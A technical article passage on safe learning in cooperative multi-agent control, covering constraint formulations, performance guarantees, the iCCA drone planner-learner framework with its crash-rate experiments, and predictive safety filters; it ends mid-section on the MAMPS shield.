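# Safe learning in cooperative multi-agent control: guarantees on performance and safety, and when they fail

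## What it means for a team of learning controllers to be safe and to improve

Safe learning in cooperative multi-agent control studies how a team of machines, such as warehouse robots, delivery drones or automated vehicles, can improve at a shared task by trial and error without doing damage in the process. It combines two older fields, control theory and reinforcement learning. Control theory uses a model of how a machine moves to prove what a given controller will make it do. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from data by trying actions, receiving numerical rewards, and shifting towards the actions that earned more. According to *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), control theory offers guarantees for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning adapts well to new conditions but lacks formal guarantees.

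A learning controller improves by trying new actions, some of which can cause accidents such as drone crashes. Researchers therefore try to prove that a learning team stays safe and performs well. Both "safe" and "performs well" have several meanings, and a theorem that holds under one meaning often fails under another.

### From one agent to a team

The state of a system is the set of quantities that matter for what it does next. For a drone, the state is mainly its position, orientation and velocity, and an action is a command to its motors. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where x is the state, u the action, k the time step and w a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A policy, or controller, picks an action for each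 state, sometimes at random with set probabilities.

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state (which depend only on the present state and action), a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return of a policy π is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting less: J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

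*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) models a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the Markov decision process to teams. At each step, all agents act simultaneously, and the next state depends on all their actions. Each agent receives its own observation, but the team receives a single reward, which makes the problem cooperative. Since no agent sees the full state, each benefits from remembering its past observations and actions, and its local policy maps that history to an action. A policy that uses only the latest observation can perform arbitrarily worse.

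A joint policy is the rule by which all the agents together choose their actions. In Amato's model it is a product policy: each agent draws its action independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one, and each goes ahead with probability one half. Both enter a quarter of the time, and neither enters another quarter. If both could see the same coin toss, they could use it to send exactly one through every time. Without constraints the team doesn't need the coin, because some deterministic joint policy, such as "robot 1 goes first", is always optimal. Under a limit on average cost the team may need it, because the best policy may have to randomise.

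Most cooperative systems learn through centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's actions. After deployment, each agent has only its own observations and any messages the design allows. In a common version, a critic guides the agents' policies during training. The critic is a neural network that estimates the return from the full state and the joint action, and engineers discard it after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach to cooperative learning, and as a design principle more than an algorithm.

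### Hard, probabilistic and expected-cost constraints

Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements by strength. A hard constraint must hold at every step of every run. For example, two drones must never come within half a metre of each other. A probabilistic constraint must hold with at least a stated probability. An expected-cost constraint assigns a number to each violation and limits the average total per run, so single runs may exceed the limit. Real systems often mix these types, with hard limits on motor commands and softer ones on position.

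A probabilistic constraint can apply to each step or to the whole run, and the difference is large. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each step. A team that satisfies its constraint with probability 99.9% at each step, independently, has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the system to stay in the safe region for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

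*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning researchers use the expected-cost constraint most, because it fits the mathematics of returns, with cost adding up over time just as reward does. It is also the weakest constraint. For example, a drone team might have a limit of 1 on its average cost per run, where a light scrape costs 1 and a crash that destroys the team costs 1,000. One policy causes a light scrape in every run. Another flies perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and destroys the team in the remaining one. Both have an average cost of exactly 1, so both meet the limit. A lower limit makes the crash rarer, but only a limit of zero rules it out. A constraint on the tail of the distribution would distinguish the two policies, because the average cost over the worst 1% of runs is 1 for the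 policy that scrapes and 100 for the one that crashes. The survey notes that such tail constraints usually break the linear structure that makes expected costs convenient.

A suitable choice of cost brings the expected-cost and probabilistic versions close together. If entering a failure state costs 1 and happens at most once per run, and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is the probability of failure. This no longer holds with discounting. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.01 would permit a 7% chance of crashing at that step. If instead every step in the unsafe region costs 1, a limit of δ on the undiscounted total keeps the probability of any violation at or below δ, but it also excludes some policies that the probabilistic constraint would allow. For example, a policy that enters the unsafe region in 1% of runs and stays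 there for 50 steps has an expected cost of 0.5. Mestres and colleagues point out more generally that the two formulations are not equivalent, even though an expected-cost limit can imply a probabilistic one.

One intermediate form, described in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), requires the total cost of a run to stay within budget with probability 1. This removes the averaging over runs but still permits violations within a run. Another, in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), limits each step separately, so low cost at one step cannot offset high cost at another.

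Each of these requirements can apply to the final policy or to every policy the learner tries during training. Kushwaha and colleagues report that most theoretical results concern the final policy. Guarantees that hold throughout training are much harder to get and typically require more, such as a safe initial policy or assumptions about the dynamics.

### Why a state can meet every constraint and still be unsafe

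LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, imagines a robotic vehicle driving at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle has not hit the wall yet, but it will whatever it does next. The paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced the general concept of a state from which every possible future path eventually leads to a collision with a fixed or moving obstacle.

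The stopping distance from speed v with braking deceleration a is v²/2a. An agent that moves at 2 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s² therefore needs 0.33 m to stop, and two such agents heading straight for each other need a gap of 0.67 m. At 0.5 m they still satisfy the constraint "do not touch", but even if both immediately brake as hard as they can, they collide at 1 m/s each. Because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, doubling the speed to 4 m/s raises the necessary gap to 2.67 m.

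This arithmetic identifies the states from which the agents can stay safe. Let d be the gap and v₁ and v₂ the two speeds, and keep only the states in which d − (v₁² + v₂²)/2a is at least zero. When both agents brake fully, the gap and the sum of their stopping distances shrink at the same rate, v₁ + v₂, so the difference stays constant until both stop. A pair that starts in this set can therefore always stay in it. A set of acceptable states is called an invariant safe set if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system in the set, so that the system can stay there for ever. Schoellig and colleagues treat this idea as central to safety in control. Safety filters, which pass safe proposed actions and change unsafe ones before the machine executes them, rely on some form of it.

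The guarantee depends on the dynamics used in the calculation. If worn brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of the 6 the designer assumed, the pair needs 0.8 m to stop, and the set computed for 0.67 m is no longer invariant. This is an example of model error, the difference between the dynamics a controller assumes and those of the real system. Designers can account for disturbances by requiring a stronger property, that some action keeps the state in the set under every disturbance within a stated bound.

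Doomed states are common when warning comes late. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests automated-driving models by placing sudden hazards in their path. With a look-ahead time of half a second, it classes 22% of the cases in one data set and 28% in another as unavoidable, because constant braking of up to 8 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. This count considers only braking along the car's original path, so swerving might still have helped in some of these cases. No cases were classed as unavoidable at the longer look-ahead times.

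### Four meanings of a performance guarantee

The weakest guarantee is that the learned policy will perform no worse than the baseline, an existing controller that is trusted to be safe and that learning is meant to improve on. In the offline version, the learner must produce a new policy from recordings of the baseline, without further trials. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) specifies this guarantee with two numbers, an admissible loss of performance and a confidence level. A well-known algorithm for the problem copies the baseline unless the recordings contain enough examples of a state and action. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the amount of data needed for the formal guarantee as substantial.

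*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) shows that no algorithm exploring on the real system can guarantee that the rewards it has collected never fall below what the baseline would have collected. Even the optimal policy sometimes earns low rewards by chance. The paper instead requires that at every moment, with high probability, the policies used so far have a combined expected reward of at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's. With α = 0.1 and a baseline that earns 100 per run, nine runs under the baseline allow a tenth with an expected return of zero, even if the return is zero because the system crashes.

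Monotonic improvement means that no policy update lowers the return. A learner that starts from the baseline and improves monotonically never does worse than the baseline in expectation, but it may stop improving long before it reaches a good policy.

Convergence to the best safe policy means that the learner approaches the highest return available under the constraints. Many convergence theorems prove less. Mestres and colleagues show that their method comes close to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, but a policy that is only locally best can also satisfy those conditions. Other theorems concern the average of all the policies tried. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, distinguish these from results about the last policy, which is the one an engineer would deploy. A learner that keeps alternating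 between a policy 10 units over the cost limit and one 10 units under it meets the limit on average but violates it half the time.

Finally, regret is the sum, over all runs so far, of the best policy's return minus the return of the policy in use. If the problem has safety constraints, the comparison must be with the best safe policy. A useful bound on regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average regret per run tends to zero. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) proved in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that an algorithm can meet such a bound and still make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as the mistakes become rare enough.

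The differences show up in invented sequences of returns. Let the baseline earn 100 per run and the best safe policy 150.

| Returns of successive policies | Never below baseline | Monotonic | Converges to best | Loss per run tends to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 120 for ever | yes | yes | no | no |
| 140, 120, 140, 120, … | yes | no | no | no |
| 40 for twenty runs, then 150 for ever | no | yes | yes | yes |
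| 150, except 0 in runs 1, 4, 9, 16, … | no | no | no | yes |

After 10,000 runs, the learner in the last row has failed completely 100 times, yet its average loss is only 1.5 per run. None of the four guarantees implies all the others, but some implications hold. If the policies converge to the best one, the loss per run must tend to zero, though perhaps very slowly. Dann and colleagues defined a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of runs that fall short by more than ε, for every ε at once, and proved that it yields both convergence and a regret bound. Uniform-PAC still allows early runs to fall far below the baseline.

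The safety counterpart of regret is the total constraint violation over all runs. Under the classic definition, a cautious run cancels out an unsafe one. Zuo and colleagues use a strict definition that adds up only the excesses. Their algorithm's total violation stays nearly constant however long it learns, and its last policy converges. Its regret grows as T^(5/6) in the number of runs T, whereas earlier methods with guarantees only for averaged policies achieve √T. Over a million runs, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 100,000 compared with 1,000. Even the strict definition counts a violation only when the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, so it leaves out rare catastrophes that don't push the average over the limit.

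### What changes when several agents act at once

*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang et al., 2023) divides safety properties into local ones, which depend on one agent's state, and global ones, which depend on the joint state. Speed limits and distance from a wall are local, while distance between agents and the connectivity of the team's radio network are global. When a property is global, actions that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Either of two robots can safely enter a doorway if the other waits, but they may collide if both enter. Similarly, either of two relay robots can leave its post if the other stays, but the team loses contact if both leave. Checking each robot's action separately cannot rule out these combinations unless the team restricts its actions in advance. For example, it could always forbid robot 2 to enter the doorway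 while robot 1 is near, but this reduces performance whenever robot 1 was not going to enter.

In the braking example, too, a gap of 0.67 m is enough because both agents brake. If one of them keeps coming at 2 m/s on a single track, the other can delay the collision only briefly by stopping.

Partial information makes the requirement stricter. If each agent needs 0.1 s to notice the other and react, each covers another 0.2 m before it starts to brake, and the pair needs 1.07 m. Agents with a shorter sensor range cannot avoid the collision at this speed, however well they have learned. Centralised training does not remove this limit. A critic with information about both agents can penalise every near miss in the simulator, which may well teach them to slow down near blind corners, but after deployment each agent still has only its own sensor readings and the messages it receives. Garg and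 colleagues call control without communication decentralised and control with it distributed, but warn that the literature uses the two words interchangeably, so a claim of "decentralised" safety may still assume a working radio link.

The remaining obstacle is the number of possible joint actions and policies. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions per step, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Amato points out that when every agent sees the full state, the team can solve the problem as if it were a single agent and give each robot its part of the solution. When agents have only local observations, the team has to search over rules that choose each agent's action based on its whole history. By Amato's count, two agents with two actions and two possible observations each already have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ deterministic joint policies over five steps, and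 in the worst case the difficulty of finding the best one grows roughly doubly exponentially.

Computing safe sets presents the same problem. The classical method for finding the largest invariant safe set works on a grid over the state space, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A robot on a flat floor has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. With 20 grid points per variable, the grid has 160,000 points for one robot and 25.6 billion for two.

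## A planner that checks the learner's actions by simulation

Computing a full safe set requires covering every joint state, which is infeasible for most teams. A test that needs less computation checks only the learner's proposed action in the present state. It simulates that action, lets a trusted controller take over, and counts how often the simulated team fails. Geramifard, Redding and How built a framework around this test, called iCCA, for teams of fuel-limited drones in *Intelligent Cooperative Control Architecture*. Their group at MIT developed it from about 2010 to 2012. In the framework's most informative experiment, the learner raised the team's return well above that of a cautious planner, but the crash rate rose from almost zero to more than a fifth of missions.

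### The planner, the learner and the risk analyser

The baseline controller in iCCA is a cooperative planner, which assigns tasks to the team using a simplified model of the world. A reinforcement learner proposes other actions, and a risk analyser decides which ones the team carries out.

The planner for drone missions was the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), an auction method that Choi, Brunet and How introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009). Redding, Geramifard and colleagues describe its two alternating phases in *Actor-Critic Policy Learning in Cooperative Planning*. First, each drone builds an ordered list of tasks, always adding the task that raises its score the most. Then neighbouring drones exchange their records of the highest bid for each task and which drone made it. The phases repeat until all drones agree on an assignment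 without conflicts. With Nₜ tasks, Nₐ drones, at most Lₜ tasks per drone and a network in which messages need at most D hops, this takes no more than max(Nₜ, LₜNₐ)·D rounds. For example, five drones that share ten tasks, take at most three each and are at most two hops apart agree within 30 rounds. In 2025, Guillet, Grand and Lesire extended the method so that agents can bid on behalf of others, which allows anything from a fully decentralised team to one under complete human control.

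The convergence proof for CBBA covers only agreement on an assignment, and the quality of that assignment depends on the model used. CBBA needs a deterministic model, so iCCA replaces uncertain rewards with their expected values, treating an 80% chance of earning 100 as a certain 80. Drones are not allowed to bid on tasks they lack the fuel for, but the fuel calculation assumes that every move succeeds.

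The learner treats the whole team as a single agent. Its state contains every drone's position and remaining fuel, the targets already visited and the time, and its action sends each drone to its next location. It therefore learns a joint policy with full information, which avoids the problems of local observation but produces very large tables. Two drones and seven locations give more than 100 million state-action combinations, and ten locations give about 9 billion.

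The experiments used two standard learning algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA keeps a table Q(s, a) of estimated returns. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and choosing a′ in the next state s′, it makes the update Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where α sets the size of the correction. In these experiments it explored with probability 10% and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. The actor-critic algorithm learns the same kind of table but chooses actions using a second table, which holds a preference for each action in each state.

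To check a proposed action, the risk analyser simulates it in the model and then lets the planner choose all later actions. A simulation ends when the team enters a forbidden state, when the mission is over, or after H steps. The analyser runs M such simulations and accepts the action if

(number of simulations that reach a forbidden state) / M < ε,

where ε is the tolerance. Otherwise the team carries out the planner's action.

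The planner thus serves as the backup policy, and the simulations estimate whether the team could still get home if the learner made no further choices. This works only if the planner is safe in the model from every state. Otherwise, the planner's own failures count against the learner's action, and the analyser rejects nearly every action the learner proposes.

The check can also fail if the simulation's horizon H is too short. In the earlier braking example, two agents 0.5 m apart collide after 0.17 s of full braking, so a simulation that stops at 0.1 s misses the collision. Fuel-limited missions have a fixed end, so H can cover all the remaining steps. For systems that run indefinitely, a finite simulation can't replace a proof that the backup policy keeps the system safe permanently. The shields in the next section provide that proof.

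### How the learner takes over from the planner

The first of the three iCCA algorithms requires an actor-critic learner. Before training, it adds a bonus to the preferences for the planner's actions, so the learner starts by imitating the planner. Each time the analyser rejects a proposed action, the algorithm subtracts the same amount (100 in the drone experiments) from the preference for that action. Since the probability of an action grows exponentially with its preference, after one rejection the learner will almost never propose that action in that state again.

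SARSA has no separate preferences to adjust, so the second algorithm controls how often the learner may make a proposal at all. It counts how many times n the team has followed the planner's action in a given state and defines

knownness = min(1, n/K).

With this probability the learner proposes an action, which still has to pass the risk check. In all other cases the planner decides and the count goes up by one. With K = 10, the planner makes the first decision in every state, and after three planner decisions the learner has a 30% chance of proposing an action. If all its proposals pass, a state needs about 29 visits on average before the learner always proposes the action there. This scheme works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but it no longer penalises rejected actions.

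In *Model Estimation Within Planning and Learning*, Geramifard, Redding and colleagues added a model that changes with experience. In their examples the model has one unknown number, the probability that a move goes wrong, and the third algorithm re-estimates it after every step. The planner replans when the estimate has changed enough. If the planner's policy changes as a result, all counts return to zero and the learner starts by following the new policy. The planner and analyser have to share the updated model, because otherwise the analyser would test proposals by simulating an outdated policy that no longer looks safe.

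The experiments started with a noise estimate of 40%, weighted as if it came from 100 earlier moves. The planner switched from a cautious plan to a bolder one when the estimate fell below 25%, which takes about 300 moves if the true noise is 20%. In a small grid world with 20% noise, the adaptive version performed as well after 4,000 steps as SARSA and fixed-model iCCA did after 8,000. Given enough time, all three performed equally well.

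### Missions in which every move succeeds

In the first drone experiments, two drones had to visit targets worth 100 to 300 each and return to base before running out of fuel or time. Some targets were open only at certain times, and some gave a reward only with a certain probability. The penalty for a crash or late return equaled the combined value of all the targets. Movement was deterministic.

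| Average return after 100,000 steps | Seven locations | Ten locations |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 635 | too large to compute |
| iCCA with actor-critic | 567 | 993 |
| CBBA planner alone | 507 | 884 |
| Actor-critic alone | 245 | −428 |

The learner improved on the planner by about 12% in both tasks. Without the planner, it did badly, and in the larger task it lost more through failed missions than it earned from targets.

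The risk check was exact here because movement was deterministic, so one simulation settled whether an action was safe. Even that simulation could be replaced with a lookup of whether each drone still had enough fuel for the shortest route home. The states in which every drone has enough fuel and enough time remains form an invariant safe set, since a drone that flies home along the shortest route uses up fuel and distance at the same rate. If the planner's own moves also stay in this set, the team satisfies a hard constraint at every step of learning, though the proof depends on every move succeeding.

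### Crash rates when moves can fail

In *UAV Cooperative Control with Stochastic Risk Models* (2011), Geramifard, Redding and colleagues gave each move a 5% chance of failing, in which case the drone burns fuel but stays where it is. The planner and the analyser used a model without this noise. Their check therefore finds no risk for a drone with exactly enough fuel for a four-move flight home, although the drone has a 19% chance of not making it.

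CBBA alone crashed in 26% of missions. Combined with SARSA in iCCA, it crashed in 18%, and its average return rose from 451 to 585. The learners without a planner crashed in more than 90%. The paper's summary calls the drop from 26% to 18% an 8% reduction in risk, meaning 8 percentage points. The 18% comes from 11 crashes in 60 runs, so its standard error is 5 points and the reduction could be due to chance. If the improvement is real, it came mostly from the learner, which experienced failed moves and their penalties, whereas the analyser had no information about them.

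A later experiment used the same 5% noise but compared two versions of the planner. The aggressive version is ordinary CBBA. The conservative one holds back three units of fuel from each drone when it plans, and releases them one at a time only if a drone would otherwise have no feasible task. Fixed-model iCCA used the conservative planner and assumed 40% noise throughout. The adaptive version started with the same planner and noise assumption but could switch to the aggressive planner. Both ran five simulations per check with a tolerance of 20%.

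| Method | Return | Crash rate | Return before crash penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA alone | 16 | 84% | 688 |
| Conservative planner | 358 | 0.2% | 359 |
| Aggressive planner | 452 | 26% | 661 |
| iCCA, fixed model | 468 | 24% | 660 |
| iCCA, adaptive model | 574 | 20% | 734 |

The first two columns of figures are from Geramifard and colleagues, and the last adds back the penalty of 800 for each crash. Fixed-model iCCA had a return 31% higher than its baseline and crashed 120 times as often. Its final policy nearly matched the aggressive planner in both reward and crash rate, so the learner had in effect undone the caution built into the conservative planner.

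An optimistic model can't explain this, because the fixed model exaggerated the noise eightfold and should have made the check stricter. The rewards explain it better. The penalty for a crash was 800, so a policy that crashed in 24% of missions lost 192 per mission on average, but it collected about 300 more from targets. With these policies, the conservative planner would have had the higher return if the penalty had been above about 1,260. Against the adaptive version, the threshold is about 1,890. A learner trained with such penalties would have learned a different policy, however. The direction of change in the two noisy experiments also fits this explanation. SARSA moved towards the crash rate that gave the highest return, which meant fewer crashes than a reckless baseline, if the 2011 difference is real, and many more than a cautious one. The risk check was too weak to prevent the increase.

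The adaptive version looks better than the fixed one on both measures, but the difference in crash rates, 20% against 24% with 100 trials each, could easily be due to chance. With 5% noise, the adaptive version's estimate drops below 25% after about 75 moves, so the aggressive planner was its baseline for nearly all of the 100,000 training steps. That planner doesn't meet the condition that the backup policy be safe in the model. If a policy crashes 26% of the time, five simulations from the start of a mission all succeed only 22% of the time, so with an accurate model the check would reject most proposals even if they added no risk.

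### What five simulations can detect

An action passes the check only if the share of simulations that fail is strictly below the tolerance ε. With M = 5 and ε = 20%, a single failure is enough to reject an action, so an action with true risk p passes with probability (1 − p)⁵. An action with a 20% risk, exactly at the limit, passes 33% of the time, and one with a 30% risk passes 17% of the time. The check also has a 23% chance of rejecting an action whose risk is only 5%.

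Repeated proposals make the planner more likely to accept a risky action by mistake. The SARSA versions of iCCA don't penalise rejected actions, so the learner can propose the same action on its next visit to the state, and the planner may accept it after a new set of simulations. Over six proposals, the action with 20% risk has a 91% chance of being accepted at least once, and taking it once can be enough to cause a crash.

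Raising the number of simulations to 100 reduces the chance of accepting an action with 30% risk to about 1%, but an action exactly at the limit still passes nearly half the time. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this weakness in a later version of the same idea by adding a safety margin. With an acceptable risk of 20% and a margin of 5 points, at most 15% of the simulated runs may fail. About 920 simulations then keep the chance of accepting an action with more than 20% risk below 1%, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples can stray from its expected value. All these figures describe risk in the model, so if the model leaves out the wind, running more simulations won't correct the error.

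### From the risk of one decision to the risk of a mission

Limiting each action's risk to ε does not limit the mission's risk to ε, even if every risk estimate is perfect. Each check estimates the risk as if the planner will take over after the proposed action, but at the next step the learner proposes another action and the analyser applies the full tolerance again. Suppose the tolerance is 20% and each of eight decisions carries a 5% risk of a crash. Every decision would pass a perfect check, but the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If each decision carried a 20% risk, that chance would be 83%.

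Geramifard and colleagues point out that the adaptive version's crash rate of about 20% matched the tolerance they had chosen. The algorithm doesn't ensure this match, because the crash rate depends on how often the learner proposes risky actions, how many decisions a mission contains and how often five simulations fail to detect the danger. With a different mission length, the same tolerance could give a much higher or lower crash rate.

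*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) calls the per-step constraints stage-wise and the whole-run constraints mission-wide. Mission-wide constraints are harder to compute with because they involve whole trajectories.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so if each of N executed actions has a true risk of at most r, the mission risk is at most N·r. For eight decisions at 20% each, this bound is 160%, which is useless. Keeping each of the eight below 0.625% is enough to keep the mission risk below 5%. But to establish so small a risk with 99% confidence, the analyser would need about 735 simulation runs without a single failure, and it would have to repeat this at every decision.

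This approach becomes too strict for long missions. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) shows that the permitted risk per step shrinks towards zero as the mission gets longer, which turns a probabilistic constraint into a hard one. Violations at successive steps often belong to the same incident, so adding up the per-step risks counts that incident more than once. The paper therefore argues for constraining the mission-wide probability directly.

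Another option is to let the learner's own policy choose the later actions in each simulation, as *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does. The estimate then includes the risks the learner would take within the look-ahead horizon. However, the check may reject an action even if a backup policy could easily have returned the team to safety afterwards. The problem of local tolerances is still a research topic. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields designed to guarantee a chosen probability of safety with older ones that apply a threshold to each action.

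### When the model has the wrong form

The adaptive algorithm assumes that some value of its noise parameter is correct for the real world. Geramifard and colleagues constructed an example, GridWorld-3, in which no value is correct. The agent's shortest route to the goal passes a danger zone. Wind disturbs the agent's moves in some cells, but the cells beside the danger zone are calm, so the short route is safe. The model has a single noise level for the entire grid, so it applies the noise learned in windy cells to the calm ones and predicts that the agent may be blown into the danger zone. The analyser then rejects the best actions, and the system can settle on an inferior policy.

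More data doesn't solve this, because the estimate converges to an average over windy and calm cells. A model with a separate noise level for each cell could represent the differences, but the learner would have to visit every cell to estimate its level, including the cells next to the danger zone.

If the model underestimates a risk, the team carries out the action and sometimes crashes, and the learner receives the penalty. If the model overestimates a risk, the team never tries the action, so the learner gets no evidence that it was safe. An overestimate can therefore last forever, and the only sign of it is that the team performs worse than it could.

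Two methods from 2026 also use a learned model but account for its uncertainty more carefully. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rebuilds its safety check every 1,000 training runs, by default from pessimistic estimates of the transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its check on a whole set of models learned from sampled transitions, and compares it with a check based on the single best-fitting model, as in iCCA. Such pessimism protects against errors caused by too little data. The section on learned dynamics explains how these error bounds work and what they assume.

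Geramifard and colleagues proposed a more drastic solution for GridWorld-3. Once the knownness of a state exceeds a threshold, the learner may act there without a check. Eventually every state passes the threshold, and the learner is then running ordinary SARSA from a good starting point. They conjecture that the process then converges to the optimal policy under certain conditions, because SARSA does.

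The conjecture is plausible, but its main condition is incompatible with safety. The convergence argument requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, including flying into the danger zone. While the check is active, it prevents some of these trials, so the argument fails. Once the check is off, nothing prevents them, and with exploration at 10% per step, 65% of ten-step missions contain at least one unchecked random choice. Knownness offers little reassurance because it counts how often the team has followed the planner's action in a state, which is no evidence that a different action is safe.

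*Model Estimation Within Planning and Learning* suggests, as a second remedy, estimating the return of the learner's policy from recorded experience and using the inaccurate model only to reduce the statistical noise of that estimate. This is also a conjecture, and the paper includes no experiments to test it.

None of the iCCA papers proves a general theorem about safety or improvement. Geramifard's doctoral thesis, *Practical reinforcement learning using representation learning and safe exploration*, lists convergence guarantees for a separate method that learns useful features of the state, but supports the planner-and-learner framework only with experimental results. The simple fuel argument covers safety in deterministic missions, and the bound N·r covers noisy ones if the model is correct and the risk estimates are accurate. No comparable argument exists for performance. The risk check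 accepts safe but useless actions, such as waiting at the base for the entire mission, so iCCA does not guarantee a return as high as the planner's. It did exceed the planner's return in the drone experiments, but these covered only three variants of one small mission, all in simulation.

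## Backup plans and shields that override unsafe actions

iCCA's simulation check estimated whether the planner could still bring the team home, but it looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Predictive safety filters and shields apply a stricter rule: an action may go ahead only if the system has a known way to stay safe for ever afterwards. The way out need not be useful. A robot that brakes and stands still makes no progress on its task, but it breaks no constraint either. Most of these ways out remain hypothetical, because at the next step the learner proposes a new action and the filter looks for a new way out.

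### A plan that ends in a safe place

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, wrote this rule as an optimisation problem, the predictive safety filter. At each step the learner proposes an action a, and the filter looks for a plan of n actions u₀, …, uₙ₋₁:

minimise ‖u₀ − a‖, subject to

- x₀ = the present state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U for i = 0, …, n − 1
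- xₙ ∈ T

A valid plan keeps the system in X, the set of states that meet the constraints, and uses only actions in U, which the motors can deliver. It ends in the terminal set T, an invariant safe set where a known controller π can keep the system. The system executes only the plan's first action, u₀. If some valid plan begins with the learner's action, the filter passes that action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest action that begins a valid plan.

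In the earlier braking example, T can contain all states in which both agents stand still without touching, and π leaves the motors off. The length of the plan then limits how fast the agents can move, because they must be able to stop before it ends. With steps of 0.05 s and n = 5, an agent that brakes at 6 m/s² can lose only 1.5 m/s in that time, so the filter has no valid plan for an agent moving at 2 m/s, even on an empty road. With n = 7, the agent can lose 2.1 m/s, which is enough to stop.

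The guarantee depends on recursive feasibility, which means that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. The proof reuses the old plan to construct that next solution.

1. At time k, the filter has a plan u₀, …, uₙ₋₁ that takes the system through x₁, x₂, … to xₙ in T.
2. The system executes u₀. If the model is exact, it arrives at x₁.
3. The remaining actions u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ lead from x₁ to xₙ through states that the filter has already checked.
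4. This remainder is one action short, so append π(xₙ). Since π keeps the system in T, the extra state is also in T and meets the constraints.
5. The result is a valid plan of n actions from the new state.

By induction, if a solution exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the system never violates a constraint. The proof holds however the learner chooses a, so it covers an untrained policy as well as a good one. If the computer runs out of time, the system can execute the next action of the old plan. This fallback matters in practice because, as Schoellig and colleagues note, the filter has to solve a nonconvex problem at every step if the dynamics are nonlinear.

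Wabersich and Zeilinger's version lets the system leave the terminal set as long as the terminal controller still prevents violations. The planning problem can then have no solution with all n steps, so the filter solves it with n − 1 steps, then n − 2, following the rest of the old plan until the terminal controller takes over. In their simulated test, a learner had to swing a pendulum from hanging down to upright without passing 185°. The terminal set contained states in which the pendulum was moving slowly within 30° of the bottom. After eight practice runs, about 30 seconds in total, the pendulum reached the top without a violation, whereas the same learner without the filter broke the limits.

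The pendulum's model came from data, so step 2 of the proof did not hold exactly. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tightened the constraints by an amount that grows along the plan. With their settings, the plan had to stay 2% inside the limits one step ahead, and the terminal set, twenty steps ahead, shrank by about 38%. They proved that every such tightening can absorb model errors up to some size. If the error stays below that size at all times with probability p, and the first problem has a solution, the system stays safe for its whole run with probability at least p. The theorem also requires that feedback can correct small deviations from the plan.

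For drones, the assumption of a safe terminal set usually fails first. A plan cannot safely end with a drone hovering, because the drone will fall when its battery is empty. A valid terminal set would have to include a separate landing site within range of each drone. The assumption of a safe start can also fail, for example when a gust pushes the system into a state with no valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mode for this case, which permits constraint violations at a penalty and steers the system back to states where the original problem has a solution.

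### MAMPS: braking only the agents that must brake

A filter that plans for a whole team has to optimise every agent's actions jointly. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) avoids this by fixing the backup policy in advance and only simulating it. Its algorithm, multi-agent model predictive shielding, relies on stable states, where all agents are at rest and apart, and recoverable states, from which the agents can reach a stable state without a collision if they all brake as hard as possible.

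The simplest shield lets all agents follow the learned policy if the next state is recoverable, and otherwise makes all of them brake. One robot heading for a pillar then stops the whole team. MAMPS instead proceeds as follows:

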